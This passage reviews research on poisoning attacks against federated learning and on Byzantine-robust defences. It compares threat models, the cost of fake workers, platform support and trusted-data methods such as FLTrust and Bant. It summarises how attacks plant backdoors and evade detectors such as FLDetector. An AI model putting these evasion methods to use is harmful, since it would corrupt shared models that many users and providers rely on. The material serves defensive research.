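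Even smaller shifts were enough to plant a backdoor. With 12 hostile workers out of 51 and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, Baruch and colleagues trained models to give a chosen label to any image with a bright square in one corner. On MNIST, the trigger worked on at least 99.9% of images under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, while accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 81% to 95% of images, and accuracy fell by four to eight points.

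Fang and colleagues tested attackers who fit their updates to the server's rule. In each round, the hostile workers estimate whether each parameter is about to rise or fall, then push it the other way as far as the rule allows. The experiments used 100 workers, 20 of them hostile. The table shows the share of MNIST test images that a neural network misclassified. Attackers with partial knowledge see only the data and models of the workers they control, while those with full knowledge see every worker's.

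| Aggregation rule | No attack | Label flipping | Fitted attack, partial knowledge | Fitted attack, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Krum was by far the worst of the three rules against the fitted attack, but a researcher who tested only label flipping would have concluded that Krum was unaffected and that the median was the weakest. Random noise from the hostile workers did almost no damage to any of the rules. Fang and colleagues also assumed that the server knew exactly how many workers were hostile and set its rule accordingly, an advantage that a real server would lack.

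Fang and colleagues also tried two extra filters that use a validation dataset to remove updates that make the model worse. The better filter stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean but not the one designed for Krum.

Later attacks needed even less information. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) introduced PoisonedFL, in which the attacker adds fake workers to the system instead of taking over real ones. The attacker does not know which defence the server uses and has no access to honest workers' data or updates. It sees only the shared model, which the server has to send to every worker it selects.

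PoisonedFL corrects a weakness in earlier attacks, in which the attacker chose a new direction each round and so partly undid the effect of previous rounds. When Xie and colleagues ran the Fang attack for thousands of rounds against the trimmed mean, more than 40% of the hostile updates' coordinates changed sign between rounds late in training, and the model recovered. In PoisonedFL, the attacker picks a random direction at the start and pushes the model that way throughout. The attacker also checks whether the shared model is moving in that direction. If it isn't, the attacker concludes that the server is filtering out the fake workers' updates and makes them smaller.

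The default experiment had 1,200 genuine workers and 240 fake ones. The fakes made up 16.7% of all workers, which Xie and colleagues report as 20% because they count fake workers relative to genuine ones. The server selected a tenth of all workers in each round, so about 24 of the 144 selected were fake. Across five datasets, each tested with eight defences and with plain averaging, the attack raised the error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model ended up close to random guessing or worse.

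FLDetector, one of the defeated defences, shows why researchers distrust assumptions about how attackers behave. It identifies hostile workers by looking for updates that are inconsistent from round to round, as they were in earlier attacks. PoisonedFL's updates are consistent, so FLDetector misses them. Xie and colleagues then designed a detector for updates that always point the same way. They evaded it by reversing a small random part of the direction in each round, which made the attack only a little less effective.

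These results show that a defense's success against known attacks is weak evidence that it will withstand the next one, but they do not show that attacks on this scale are likely. Xie and colleagues argue that faking workers is practical because an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop. However, to match the ratio in their experiment on an app with ten million genuine users, an attacker would need two million fake phones.

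### How a defence with a proof can still fail

The Byzantine threat model already allows everything that the hostile workers did in these experiments. It may seem surprising that Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean failed, since they all come with proofs. Playing devil's advocate, a reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) asked whether the paper was stating a tautology if its message was that defences fail outside their working hypothesis.

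The published version of *A Little Is Enough* states that its attack works when the variance between honest workers' gradients is high enough. Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for Krum only under the hypothesis that this variance is small compared with the true gradient. By their formula, if two of ten workers are hostile, an honest gradient's typical distance from the true gradient must be less than one sixth of the true gradient's length. If 12 of 51 workers are hostile, as in most of the experiments in *A Little Is Enough*, it must be less than about 1/23 of that length.

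That is hard to achieve with gradients computed from small samples. It gets harder as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero near the best model, while the sampling noise may not. Blanchard and colleagues suggest larger samples, but reducing the noise to a quarter takes sixteen times as many examples per update.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee may be weaker than it seems. Fang and colleagues note that many of the bounds describe only how the error shrinks as the data grows and ignore constant factors. An error a hundred times larger can satisfy the same bound, so their attack could do great damage without contradicting the theory. Xie and colleagues add that limiting how far attackers can move the model's parameters does not necessarily limit how many more mistakes the model makes.

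The record of broken defences is therefore strong evidence against judging a defence by how it handles known attacks. It is much weaker evidence that existing proofs protect real systems, because those proofs cover everything hostile workers might do but only if the honest workers' updates are similar enough. Researchers who hold the worst-case position can respond by proving guarantees under more realistic conditions, as Allouah and colleagues and Gaucher and colleagues attempt to do in their work on heterogeneity.

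### How much attackers need to know

A common objection is that nobody could know as much as the Byzantine workers in these papers. Chen and colleagues let them know all the data in the system, the server's program and even the random numbers it generates, but federated learning is designed so that nobody has all the data. Some researchers who design attacks agree. Fang and colleagues say that full knowledge has limited applicability in practice and use it only to estimate the most damage an attacker could do. Xie and colleagues call it "notably impractical" to take over enough genuine workers to obtain such knowledge.

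Hiding information from attackers does not offer much protection. In Fang and colleagues' experiment with Krum, attackers who saw only their own workers' data did almost as much damage as attackers who saw everything. PoisonedFL worked without any of this information. By pushing the model in a consistent direction, it did more damage in most of Xie and colleagues' tests against a defence than older attacks in which the attacker could see every honest update.

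Some information is also impossible or undesirable to hide from attackers. Workers must receive the model to train it, so anyone who controls a worker can watch it change. Fang and colleagues note that a provider may publish its aggregation rule to win users' trust. Keeping the rule secret would not be a reliable defence anyway, because Fang and colleagues found that updates designed for one rule often damaged models trained with another, though to varying degrees.

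The attacker's knowledge does matter in some cases. When Fang and colleagues trained a simpler model, logistic regression, on MNIST with the trimmed mean, the error rose from 12% to 23% when the attacker had partial knowledge and to 52% when it had full knowledge. A defence that failed against the omniscient attacker might have been acceptable against the more realistic one with partial knowledge.

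Secrecy is most useful when it protects a fresh random choice by the server. Chen and colleagues reject the idea of averaging a randomly selected subset of the gradients, partly because their attackers know in advance which ones the server will select. A real server could keep the selection secret, but a single enormous value would still ruin the average whenever it was included. Random grouping, as in the DETOX example from the first section, benefits more clearly from secrecy, because an attacker who does not know the groups cannot deliberately place a majority in any of them. Assuming an omniscient attacker rules out such defences, even where the server could easily keep the secret.

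## The case for assuming the attackers a deployed system would face

Google uses federated learning to train the next-word prediction model in Gboard, its keyboard app, which has about a billion installations. Research on attacks often assumes that 25% of workers are hostile, which for Gboard would mean an attacker who controls 250 million Android devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues use this example to argue that conclusions from worst-case analysis, though interesting in theory, do not carry over to large deployed systems. Two of the four researchers, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.

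### From eight threat models to two

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only untargeted attacks, by attackers who can read honest data only on the devices they control. They classify these attackers by whether they alter updates or only data, whether they see the model during training, and whether they act once before training or keep adapting. The researchers reject six of the eight combinations.

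| Attacker alters | Sees the model | Acts | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | No | Once or throughout | Contradictory, because breaking into a device reveals the model |
| Updates | Yes | Once | Unreasonable, because this attacker could do more harm by adapting |
| Updates | Yes | Throughout | Realistic |
| Data | No | Once | Realistic |
| Data | No | Throughout | Impractical, because the attacker sees nothing to adapt to |
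| Data | Yes | Once or throughout | Unreasonable, because this attacker could alter updates instead |

The two threat models that remain are data poisoning by an attacker who cannot see the model and model poisoning by one who can. Part of the reasoning is that a phone makes predictions with one model and trains another, so an attacker who uses the app learns nothing about the model being trained.

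It also assumes that attackers always choose the most powerful method available to them, which may not hold if the server filters out powerful attacks. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) describes an attacker who runs code on the device but alters neither the data nor the finished update. The code only chooses which genuine examples the worker trains on, favouring those the model gets most wrong. The model still does well on its training data but gets worse on new data, and the updates look like those from normal training. This attacker adapts throughout training but uses only clean data, a combination the table does not allow for.

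### How many workers an attacker could control

The ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical differ from those in earlier research on untargeted attacks in almost every respect.

| Setting | Practical range | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile share, data poisoning | Up to 0.1% | 20% to 50% |
| Hostile share, model poisoning | Up to 0.01% | 20% to 50% |
| Number of workers | 1,000 to 10 billion cross-device, 2 to 100 cross-silo | 50 to 100 |
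| Workers in each round | A small fraction cross-device, all of them cross-silo | All of them |
| Examples held by a hostile data poisoner | Up to 100 times the honest average | About the honest average |

The proposed ranges allow data poisoners the larger share because these attackers do not have to break into anything. The ranges also allow them far more poisoned data than earlier researchers did, and so do not favour the defender on every point.

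The two percentages come from surveys of federated learning, including *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, which Kairouz co-wrote, and from discussions among experts at a Google workshop in 2020. They are order-of-magnitude estimates by people who know production systems well, not counts of hostile workers in a real system, and outsiders cannot check them.

### What it would cost to control more

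The main argument for assuming such low shares is cost. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a physical device at about $25, and the attacker must also gain full control of its software. In a system with a billion devices, buying 0.01% of them, or 100,000 devices, would cost $2.5 million. Buying a quarter of them would cost $6.25 billion.

An attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of already hijacked devices) or build one by exploiting security holes in a popular app or software library. Either way, the devices have to get past anti-malware scans and Android's own checks for tampering. The attacker may also need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change. The researchers point out that a team with such access and skill could earn more from stolen logins, advertising fraud, bank fraud or ransomware. If it wanted the app to misbehave,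 it could change the app directly.

That reasoning fits criminals who want money, but it fits a business rival less well. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe such a rival when they explain why untargeted attacks matter. Their example is a company that gains an advantage by slightly lowering the accuracy of a competing service.

The cost argument is also weaker for smaller systems. At $25 per device, a quarter of the devices in a system of one million would cost $6.25 million. In a system of 10,000, a quarter would cost $62,500, which many companies could afford. The proposed limits of 0.1% and 0.01% still apply to every cross-device system with 1,000 or more workers.

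Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an insider at the company that makes the app a more plausible route to compromising 10% or more of the workers. But an insider could probably take control of the server too, and research on robust aggregation assumes a trustworthy server, so a better aggregation rule would not stop this attacker. The same argument does not apply to someone who tampers with a software library used in many apps, another route the researchers list, because that person might reach a large share of phones without touching the server.

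When the workers are banks or hospitals rather than phones, an attacker would have to break into an organisation with professionally maintained software and stay there throughout training, or several organisations would have to collude in breach of contract. The researchers do not accept large data breaches as counterexamples, because those were brief and the thieves stole information without changing the systems. They conclude that model poisoning is impractical in cross-silo learning and study only customers or patients who supply false data. If that conclusion is wrong, these systems cannot rely on the hostile share being tiny, because one hostile worker among 100 or fewer is at least 1%.

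### Testing the two attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated cross-device training on three public datasets, since companies do not release the data from real deployments.

| Dataset | Task | Workers | Selected per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Recognise handwritten letters and digits (62 classes) | 34,000 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | Recognise objects in photographs (10 classes) | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
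| Purchase | Classify shopping records (100 classes) | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |

FEMNIST contains the handwriting of 3,400 people. The researchers divided each person's data among ten workers, which left about 20 images per worker, fewer than the 50 they consider a realistic minimum.

The researchers gave the attackers several advantages, including knowledge of the server's aggregation rule and the ability to pool their data and updates. For data poisoning, they flipped labels, in some runs to the label to which a stand-in model gave the lowest probability, and adjusted the amount of false data to suit each aggregation rule. For model poisoning, they tested a new attack alongside published ones, including Little Is Enough and the Fang attack. In the new attack, a hostile worker runs training in reverse, so that the model makes more errors on normal data, and then scales the resulting update to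 the length that moves the server's output furthest.

Ordinary averaging has no filter to evade, so attackers facing it multiplied their updates by an enormous constant, such as 10²⁰. The accuracy under averaging in the table comes from the paper's introduction.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of workers | Model poisoning by 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
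| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are unreliable. In the paper's introduction, data poisoning lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points and model poisoning lowers it by 10. In the results section, data poisoning lowers it by about 5 points and model poisoning by about 2, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. Shejwalkar and colleagues' manuscript for the 2022 conference contains the same contradiction. Both versions later describe the harm from data poisoning as negligible for poisoned datasets of the same size, which fits a loss of 2 points better than one of 5. No similar passage helps decide between the two figures for model poisoning.

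Another problem with the 0.01% column is that this share amounts to 3.4 workers on FEMNIST but only half a worker on Purchase and a tenth of a worker on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not explain how they simulated a fraction of a worker. They may have inserted hostile updates at random at the matching rate. If they had made one of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 workers hostile, the share would have been 0.1%, ten times their limit.

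The researchers conclude that averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to the established belief that a single hostile worker can stop the model from learning. They attribute this to sampling, since the server selects so few workers that many rounds include no attacker. The result also depends on their measure of damage, which compares the highest accuracy the model reaches in *any* round with and without the attack. By their own account, one enormous update completely ruins an averaged model, so the small losses in accuracy in the table probably show how far training had got before the first such update arrived. A provider who kept testing the model and saved the best version would suffer only that loss, but one who used the final version might be left with a useless model.

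Even in the table, some losses are significant by the researchers' own standard. They call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production system when explaining why untargeted attacks matter. Model poisoning did more damage than that on Purchase and, if the introduction is right, on FEMNIST. These results support using some defence, though possibly a very simple one.

### Simple defences against small numbers

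The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which applies Krum repeatedly and averages the updates it selects. At practical shares of hostile workers, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any dataset under any of the three rules. The reduction mostly stayed below one point even when 1% of workers were hostile, 100 times the practical limit for model poisoning.

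Norm bounding did as well as the other two rules at these shares and takes much less computation. To combine 5,000 updates by norm bounding, the server only has to measure the length of each. Multi-Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, about 12.5 million distances, each calculated across all the model's parameters. With 10% of workers hostile, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10, although the trimmed mean, unlike norm bounding, has a convergence proof.

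Some aggregation rules with robustness proofs also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, training without hostile workers reached 86.6% accuracy with averaging, norm bounding or the trimmed mean. It reached 86.2% with Multi-Krum, 84.2% with the median, 81.1% with Bulyan and 46.9% with Krum. A provider that adopted Krum would lose about 40 percentage points of accuracy to guard against attackers who, on these estimates, would reduce the accuracy of undefended averaging by less than four points.

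One test ran training for 5,000 rounds with the strongest model poisoning attack and 0.1% of workers hostile. Norm bounding lost up to five points, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected. This may be because norm bounding shortens hostile updates without removing them, so their small effects can add up. The test was too short to show how this loss would develop for a provider that trains a model continuously for years.

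An even simpler remedy for data poisoning is to cap how much data each worker can hold. In the main experiments, each hostile worker could hold 20,000 or 50,000 false examples, about a thousand times as many as an honest worker. When the researchers varied this number, larger poisoned datasets did somewhat more damage, and a cap of 100 times the honest average made data poisoning almost harmless under the robust rules. Under averaging, the benefit of the cap varied with the dataset. The server cannot see how much data a worker holds, so software on the device would have to enforce the cap. That should work against data poisoners, who by definition have not broken into the device.

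In the cross-silo experiments, 50 organisations trained on data from many users, some of whom supplied false data. The false data had no noticeable effect in either arrangement the researchers tried, even under averaging. When they spread the hostile users evenly, honest users outweighed them, and when they concentrated the hostile users in a few organisations, the honest organisations outweighed the affected ones.

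### What the position takes for granted

All of these results depend on keeping the hostile share low, and the cost estimates assume that an attacker needs a real device for each hostile worker. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already have adequate protection against Sybil attacks. They argue that if an attacker can operate millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning. They cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. The report shows that a large company can remove fake accounts on that scale, but also that many people try to create them.

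This is sensible advice to a provider, but as an argument about aggregation rules, it leaves the hardest part of the problem to the checks on devices. Norm bounding is enough if those checks work, but the experiments do not show how well they work.

The conclusions also do not cover backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an experiment in which one attacker made an averaged model misclassify a chosen example every time, and they note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best available defences. A provider worried about backdoors therefore cannot rely on their finding that small numbers of attackers are harmless.

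Finally, the experiments cover only the attacks known in 2021 and the researchers' own additions. The broken defences described in the previous section are a reason for caution, although an attacker controlling one worker in 10,000 would need a far more powerful attack than earlier ones to do serious damage. A proof for the case in which the server samples a small fraction of all workers, which the researchers list as an open problem, would support their position more strongly than further experiments.

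### Disagreement over price and numbers

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about fake workers. *MPAF* (2022) accepts that genuine phones are hard to take over, because the attacker must get past anti-malware software and then avoid detection while the attack runs. It therefore proposes adding fake workers, because free Android emulators make them cheap to run. Xie and colleagues later took the same approach with PoisonedFL.

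*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices this at a dollar per fake worker. The experiment in the table had 3,400 honest workers and a server that used norm bounding.

| Fake workers | Share of all workers | Cost | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 | 5% | $179 | 1.4 points |
| 378 | 10% | $378 | 3.7 points |
| 850 | 20% | $850 | 7.5 points |
| 1,458 | 30% | $1,458 | 17.0 points |

At $25 each, 850 real phones would cost $21,250, which is 25 times the price of the same number of fakes. If the server cannot tell an emulator from a phone, cost alone gives a small system almost no protection. It still gives a very large system some, because an attacker who wanted to make up 20% of the workers in a system with a billion honest devices would need 250 million fakes, which would cost $250 million even at a dollar each.

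The accuracy figures partly support Shejwalkar and colleagues. Norm bounding still kept the accuracy loss below two points when 5% of workers were hostile, which is 50 times the upper limit they give for data poisoning. The two papers disagree much more about what share of workers an attacker could control than about how norm bounding performs at a given share.

*XFED* (2026) disputes the estimate on different grounds. It cites real cases of malware that ran on devices without their owners noticing, and considers this a more realistic way to gain a significant share of workers than faking them, the reverse of the judgement in *MPAF*. Its hostile workers also never communicate with each other. Each device creates its own harmful update from what it can see locally, which removes some of the effort of running a botnet. The malware cases show that silent infection is possible, but not what share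 of one app's users an attacker could infect, and the disagreement depends on that share.

Supporters of the realistic approach have not agreed on what share of workers to treat as hostile either. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, repeat the argument about the cost of a botnet and add further restrictions. In their threat model, hostile workers take part only when the server happens to select them, never see honest workers' updates and do not magnify their own. They report that attacks often look stronger in idealised tests than under these conditions. Yet they treat hostile shares of 1% to 10% as practical, 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. At $25 per device, controlling 1% of a billion devices would cost $250 million.

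One reason may be convenience. Chen, Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 workers, so a single hostile worker is already 1%. Liu, Wang and Yuan likewise say that they follow production settings, but they allow up to 10% of workers to be hostile. They report that their BadSampler attack lowered accuracy by 8.98% against FLTrust, a defence that gives each update a trust score. That result is serious if an attacker can control so many workers, but it doesn't show what one hostile worker in 1,000 could do. Hostile shares in experiments described as practical now range from 0.01% to 10%, so readers need to check the share used in each one.

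### What federated-learning platforms provide

Most software for federated learning comes without any of the defences discussed so far. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compiled a list of 14 platforms from companies and universities. All offer federated averaging, a mean weighted by the amount of data each worker holds, but only three list a defence against hostile workers.

| Platform | Developer | Purpose | Listed defence |
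|---|---|---|---|
| IBM FL | IBM | Deployment | Krum |
| FedScope | Alibaba | Deployment and simulation | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| Flower | University of Cambridge | Simulation | Bulyan, Krum |
| FATE | WeBank | Deployment | None |
| MindsporeFL | Huawei | Deployment | None |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Deployment | None |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | Deployment | None |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Deployment and simulation | None |
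| FedML | University of Southern California | Deployment and simulation | None |
| TFF | Google | Simulation | None |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | Simulation | None |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | Simulation | None |
| FedLab | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | Simulation | None |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Simulation | None |

Of the eight platforms that support deployment, six list no defence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the published defences and the computation and extra infrastructure they need. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise observed that federated-learning applications used only averaging.

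The table does not show that attacks are rare, because companies may have neglected the risk rather than judged it to be low, and a provider that does not look for hostile updates is unlikely to find any. The table also lists what each platform offers, which can differ from what its users switch on or add themselves. Twelve of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one person's contribution to a model. In federated learning, this usually involves shortening long updates to a fixed length before adding noise, so some providers may already use a form of norm bounding for privacy.

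The three platforms that list defences all include Krum, Bulyan or both, which came out of worst-case research. None lists norm bounding by name, although it matched the rules that need more computation in the tests with realistic shares of attackers.

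## The case against relying on an honest majority

A server can count the accounts that send it updates, but it cannot determine who controls them. Suppose 1,000 people train a model through an app, and one attacker mounts a Sybil attack by registering 1,500 fake workers. The attacker is one of 1,001 participants but supplies 60% of the updates. John Douceur described this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can rule out such attacks only under unrealistic conditions.

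Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024) do not assume an honest majority in *LiD-FL* because of Sybil attacks, in which one attacker joins under many fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues want the provider to block fake accounts before they join. Researchers who hold the third position want training to work even if that screening fails.

Ordinary robust aggregation cannot protect training when attackers control most of the workers, because it follows the majority. In an experiment by Liu, Shan and colleagues, 21 of 35 workers were hostile. A neural network trained on FEMNIST with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or norm bounding fell to 1% accuracy or less under at least one of six attacks, and plain averaging did no better.

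The proof that no server can tolerate a dishonest majority assumes that the server has no trusted data, cannot tell the workers apart and must give a single answer. Researchers have found ways to drop each assumption.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small reference dataset, so that it can judge each update separately instead of looking for agreement among the workers. In every round, the server takes five steps:

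1. It trains the current model on the reference dataset, which gives it an update of its own.
2. It measures the cosine of the angle between each worker's update and its own. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
3. It replaces negative cosines with zero. The result is the worker's trust score.
4. It rescales every worker's update to the length of its own.
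5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

Suppose four of ten workers are honest and their updates each have a cosine of 0.8. Three hostile workers send the opposite of an honest update and score zero. The other three send updates a thousand times too long, each with a cosine of 0.2. Rescaling removes the extra length. The honest workers, although a minority, receive 3.2 of the total score of 3.8, or 84% of the weight.

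An attacker who can guess the server's direction can do better. If all six hostile workers send updates with a cosine of 0.8, they receive 60% of the weight. Each update also has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, whose direction the attacker can choose. If the honest workers' own deviations cancel out, the combined update moves 0.8 in the right direction and 0.36 in the attacker's. The server still makes progress, but the attacker's influence again depends on the number of hostile workers.

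This may be why researchers disagree about FLTrust. Liu, Shan and colleagues write that it can tolerate a hostile majority, while Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, write that it relies on an honest one. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, tested FLTrust with ten workers on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 76.7% without an attack and 70.4% when six workers flipped their labels. Accuracy fell to 10%, no better than random guessing, when six workers used the Little Is Enough attack and when only four sent random vectors.

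The test may understate what FLTrust can do, because FLTrust already performed poorly in this set-up without an attack, when plain averaging reached 91.7%. Still, its failure against four hostile workers out of ten shows that a reference dataset does not automatically make a method robust, even with an honest majority.

### Using trusted data only where it is needed

A small reference dataset gives a noisy estimate of the right direction, and the noise grows with the number of parameters. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, point out that this limits earlier methods such as Zeno and one that discards updates far from the server's own. The proven error of both methods is proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of reference examples, which is about the same order as the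 error from training on the reference data alone.

Their alternative uses the fact that hostile workers who shift the average a long way in some direction also spread the updates out along it. The server looks for the directions in which the updates vary most. If the variation there exceeds a threshold, it removes workers at random, with a higher chance of removing those whose updates lie farthest out, and repeats the process until the variation no longer exceeds the threshold. For its final estimate, it uses the reference data in the most variable directions and the remaining workers' updates in all the others.

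The reference data therefore have to cover only a few directions. Let α be the honest share of workers. The proof requires more than 8/α directions, so 27 are enough when 30% of workers are honest, even if the model has thousands of parameters. Zhao and Wan bound the expected squared error of the estimated gradient by

3σ²p/N + 15λ/(2α),

plus a term that quickly becomes negligible as the number of workers grows. Here p is the number of directions taken from the reference data, σ² limits how much honest gradients vary in any direction, and λ is the threshold for removing workers. The first term comes from noise in the reference data and the second from the hostile workers who survive the filter.

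The threshold has to be at least 32σ²(1 + 2d/(αm)), where d is the number of parameters, m is the number of workers and α is the fraction of workers that are honest, so the bound is useful only if there are many workers for each parameter. In an experiment on MNIST, Zhao and Wan used 500 workers, 350 of them hostile, and a network with about 25,000 parameters, which makes the expression in brackets about 340. They acknowledge that they have no satisfactory guarantee when parameters greatly outnumber workers, as is normal in modern neural networks.

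Their method nevertheless did better than both earlier methods in this experiment, with only 50 reference images. In a simulated regression task with the same numbers of workers and reference examples, all three methods worked about equally well with 25 parameters, but only the new method gave reasonable results with 100 or more. The hostile workers in this task sent random numbers, a much weaker attack than the proof allows for.

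The proof considers two attackers. One corrupts workers at random, and the other inspects all the updates before choosing which workers to corrupt. The second can leave an unrepresentative group of honest workers, so even a server that identified them perfectly would get the wrong average. The guaranteed error bound grows in proportion to 1/√α against the first attacker and 1/α against the second, where α is the honest share of workers. If that share falls from 40% to 10%, the bound doubles against the first attacker and quadruples against the second. No method can improve on these rates when the reference dataset is small. Zhao and Wan expect real attacks to fall between these two cases.

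Both guarantees require the server to keep its reference data secret, though the attacker may know everything else, including how the server's algorithm works and what the honest workers sent. Suppose the true average is 12, but the reference data give 10. An attacker who knows this can control half the workers and change each of their reports from x to 20 − x. Half the reports then centre on 12 and half on 8, and both groups are equally far from 10. The server cannot tell which group is genuine, so the reports don't help it estimate the true average.

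### Testing each update before using it

Molodtsov and colleagues (AAAI 2026) have the server apply each update to a copy of the current model and measure how far the error on the reference data falls. The server then weights each update that reduces the error in proportion to the reduction, and gives no weight to updates that increase it.

An honest update computed from a small sample can increase the reference error by chance. To avoid penalising the worker too heavily, the server blends the worker's new weight with its weight from earlier rounds. A hostile worker could exploit this by behaving well to build up weight, so the server still excludes any update that increases the reference error in the current round.

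This method, Bant, needs only one honest worker in each round. The proof assumes that honest workers have sufficiently similar data. The final error includes one term for the remaining differences between their data and another for the mismatch between the reference sample and the distribution it came from. Ten times as much reference data would cut the second term to about a tenth but would not reduce the first. Trying out updates also takes computing power, since a server that received 5,000 updates and had 500 reference images would have to classify 2.5 million images per round.

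Molodtsov and colleagues tested Bant on electrocardiograms from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The server's reference dataset was 100 records from a public collection, so no hospital had to hand over patient data. The table gives the trained models' F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the average away from a central estimate. The researchers combined it with nearest neighbour mixing, the averaging step from *Fixing by Mixing*.

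| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Centred clipping with mixing | Bant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Three hospitals flip labels | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Three send random vectors | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Four send the honest average reversed and halved | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Two use Little Is Enough | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Bant kept most of its accuracy even when four of the five hospitals were hostile. This is better evidence than a CIFAR-10 test would give, because the task is realistic and the reference data came from a different source. However, none of the attackers adapted to Bant. An attacker who knew the method could look for updates that improve the model on common kinds of record but damage it on kinds missing from the reference data, most obviously by planting a backdoor.

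### Why a server with good data would still use workers

One objection to these methods is that a server with trusted data could train on that data alone and avoid the hostile workers.

Shestakov and colleagues tested Grad-BANT, a method that scores each update by how well it aligns with the server's own update, minus a penalty for the update's length. Workers send compressed updates to save bandwidth. Ten workers trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, with the data divided evenly at random, and six of them flipped their labels. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the trusted images alone, for as many steps as one worker would take in 200 rounds.

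| Trusted images | Trusted images alone, best accuracy | With workers, best accuracy | With workers, accuracy after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.7% | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| 500 | 43.9% | 84.1% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 | 54.2% | 83.9% | 62.2% |
| 1,500 | 60.9% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| 2,000 | 65.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% |

For training with workers, the paper's text gives figures of 91.3% with 1,500 trusted images and 89.4% with 100, both higher than those in the table it cites. The table's figures are more plausible. Elsewhere in the paper, the same method reaches 91.0% with no attackers and twice as many rounds, so it is unlikely to have reached 91.3% with six hostile workers out of ten.

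Even on the lower figures, using the workers raised the best accuracy by 23 percentage points with 1,500 trusted images and by 56 points with 100. The four honest workers had far more data than the server. A hundred images are too few to train a good classifier, but they can be enough to tell which updates are helpful. But with 1,000 images or fewer, accuracy fell sharply by the end of training. A server would need to recognise and keep the best version of the model, and a very small reference dataset may not be reliable enough for that.

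The answer to the objection also depends on the attack, because label flipping is easier to resist than some other attacks. Grad-BANT reached only 53.9% when six workers used the Little Is Enough attack and 53.4% when six sent random vectors. Both figures are below the 60.9% that 1,500 trusted images gave on their own, so a server with that many images would have done better to ignore its workers.

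Other methods did better against Little Is Enough, with three of them reaching between 86.5% and 90.3%. But when seven workers sent a reversed multiple of the honest average, the same three reached 63% to 70%, while Grad-BANT reached 82.7%. No method was best against every attack, and a server would not know in advance which attack to expect.

### When the reference data are unrepresentative

A reference dataset can also be wrong in ways that more examples of the same kind would not fix. Shestakov and colleagues state how accurate it has to be. Their proof requires that, for every setting of the model's parameters,

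‖reference gradient − true gradient‖² ≤ η₀ + η₁ · ‖true gradient‖²,

where η₁ is less than 1. If η₀ is zero, the error in the reference gradient is always smaller than the true gradient, so the reference can never point the opposite way. A positive η₀ allows some error even where the true gradient is zero, and adds at least 2η₀ to the final error bound however long training lasts.

They also repeated the test with six label flippers, using 1,500 trusted images that differed from the workers' data.

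| Trusted images | Best accuracy | Accuracy after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the workers' data | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Converted to greyscale | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Heavily altered | 76.1% | 76.1% |
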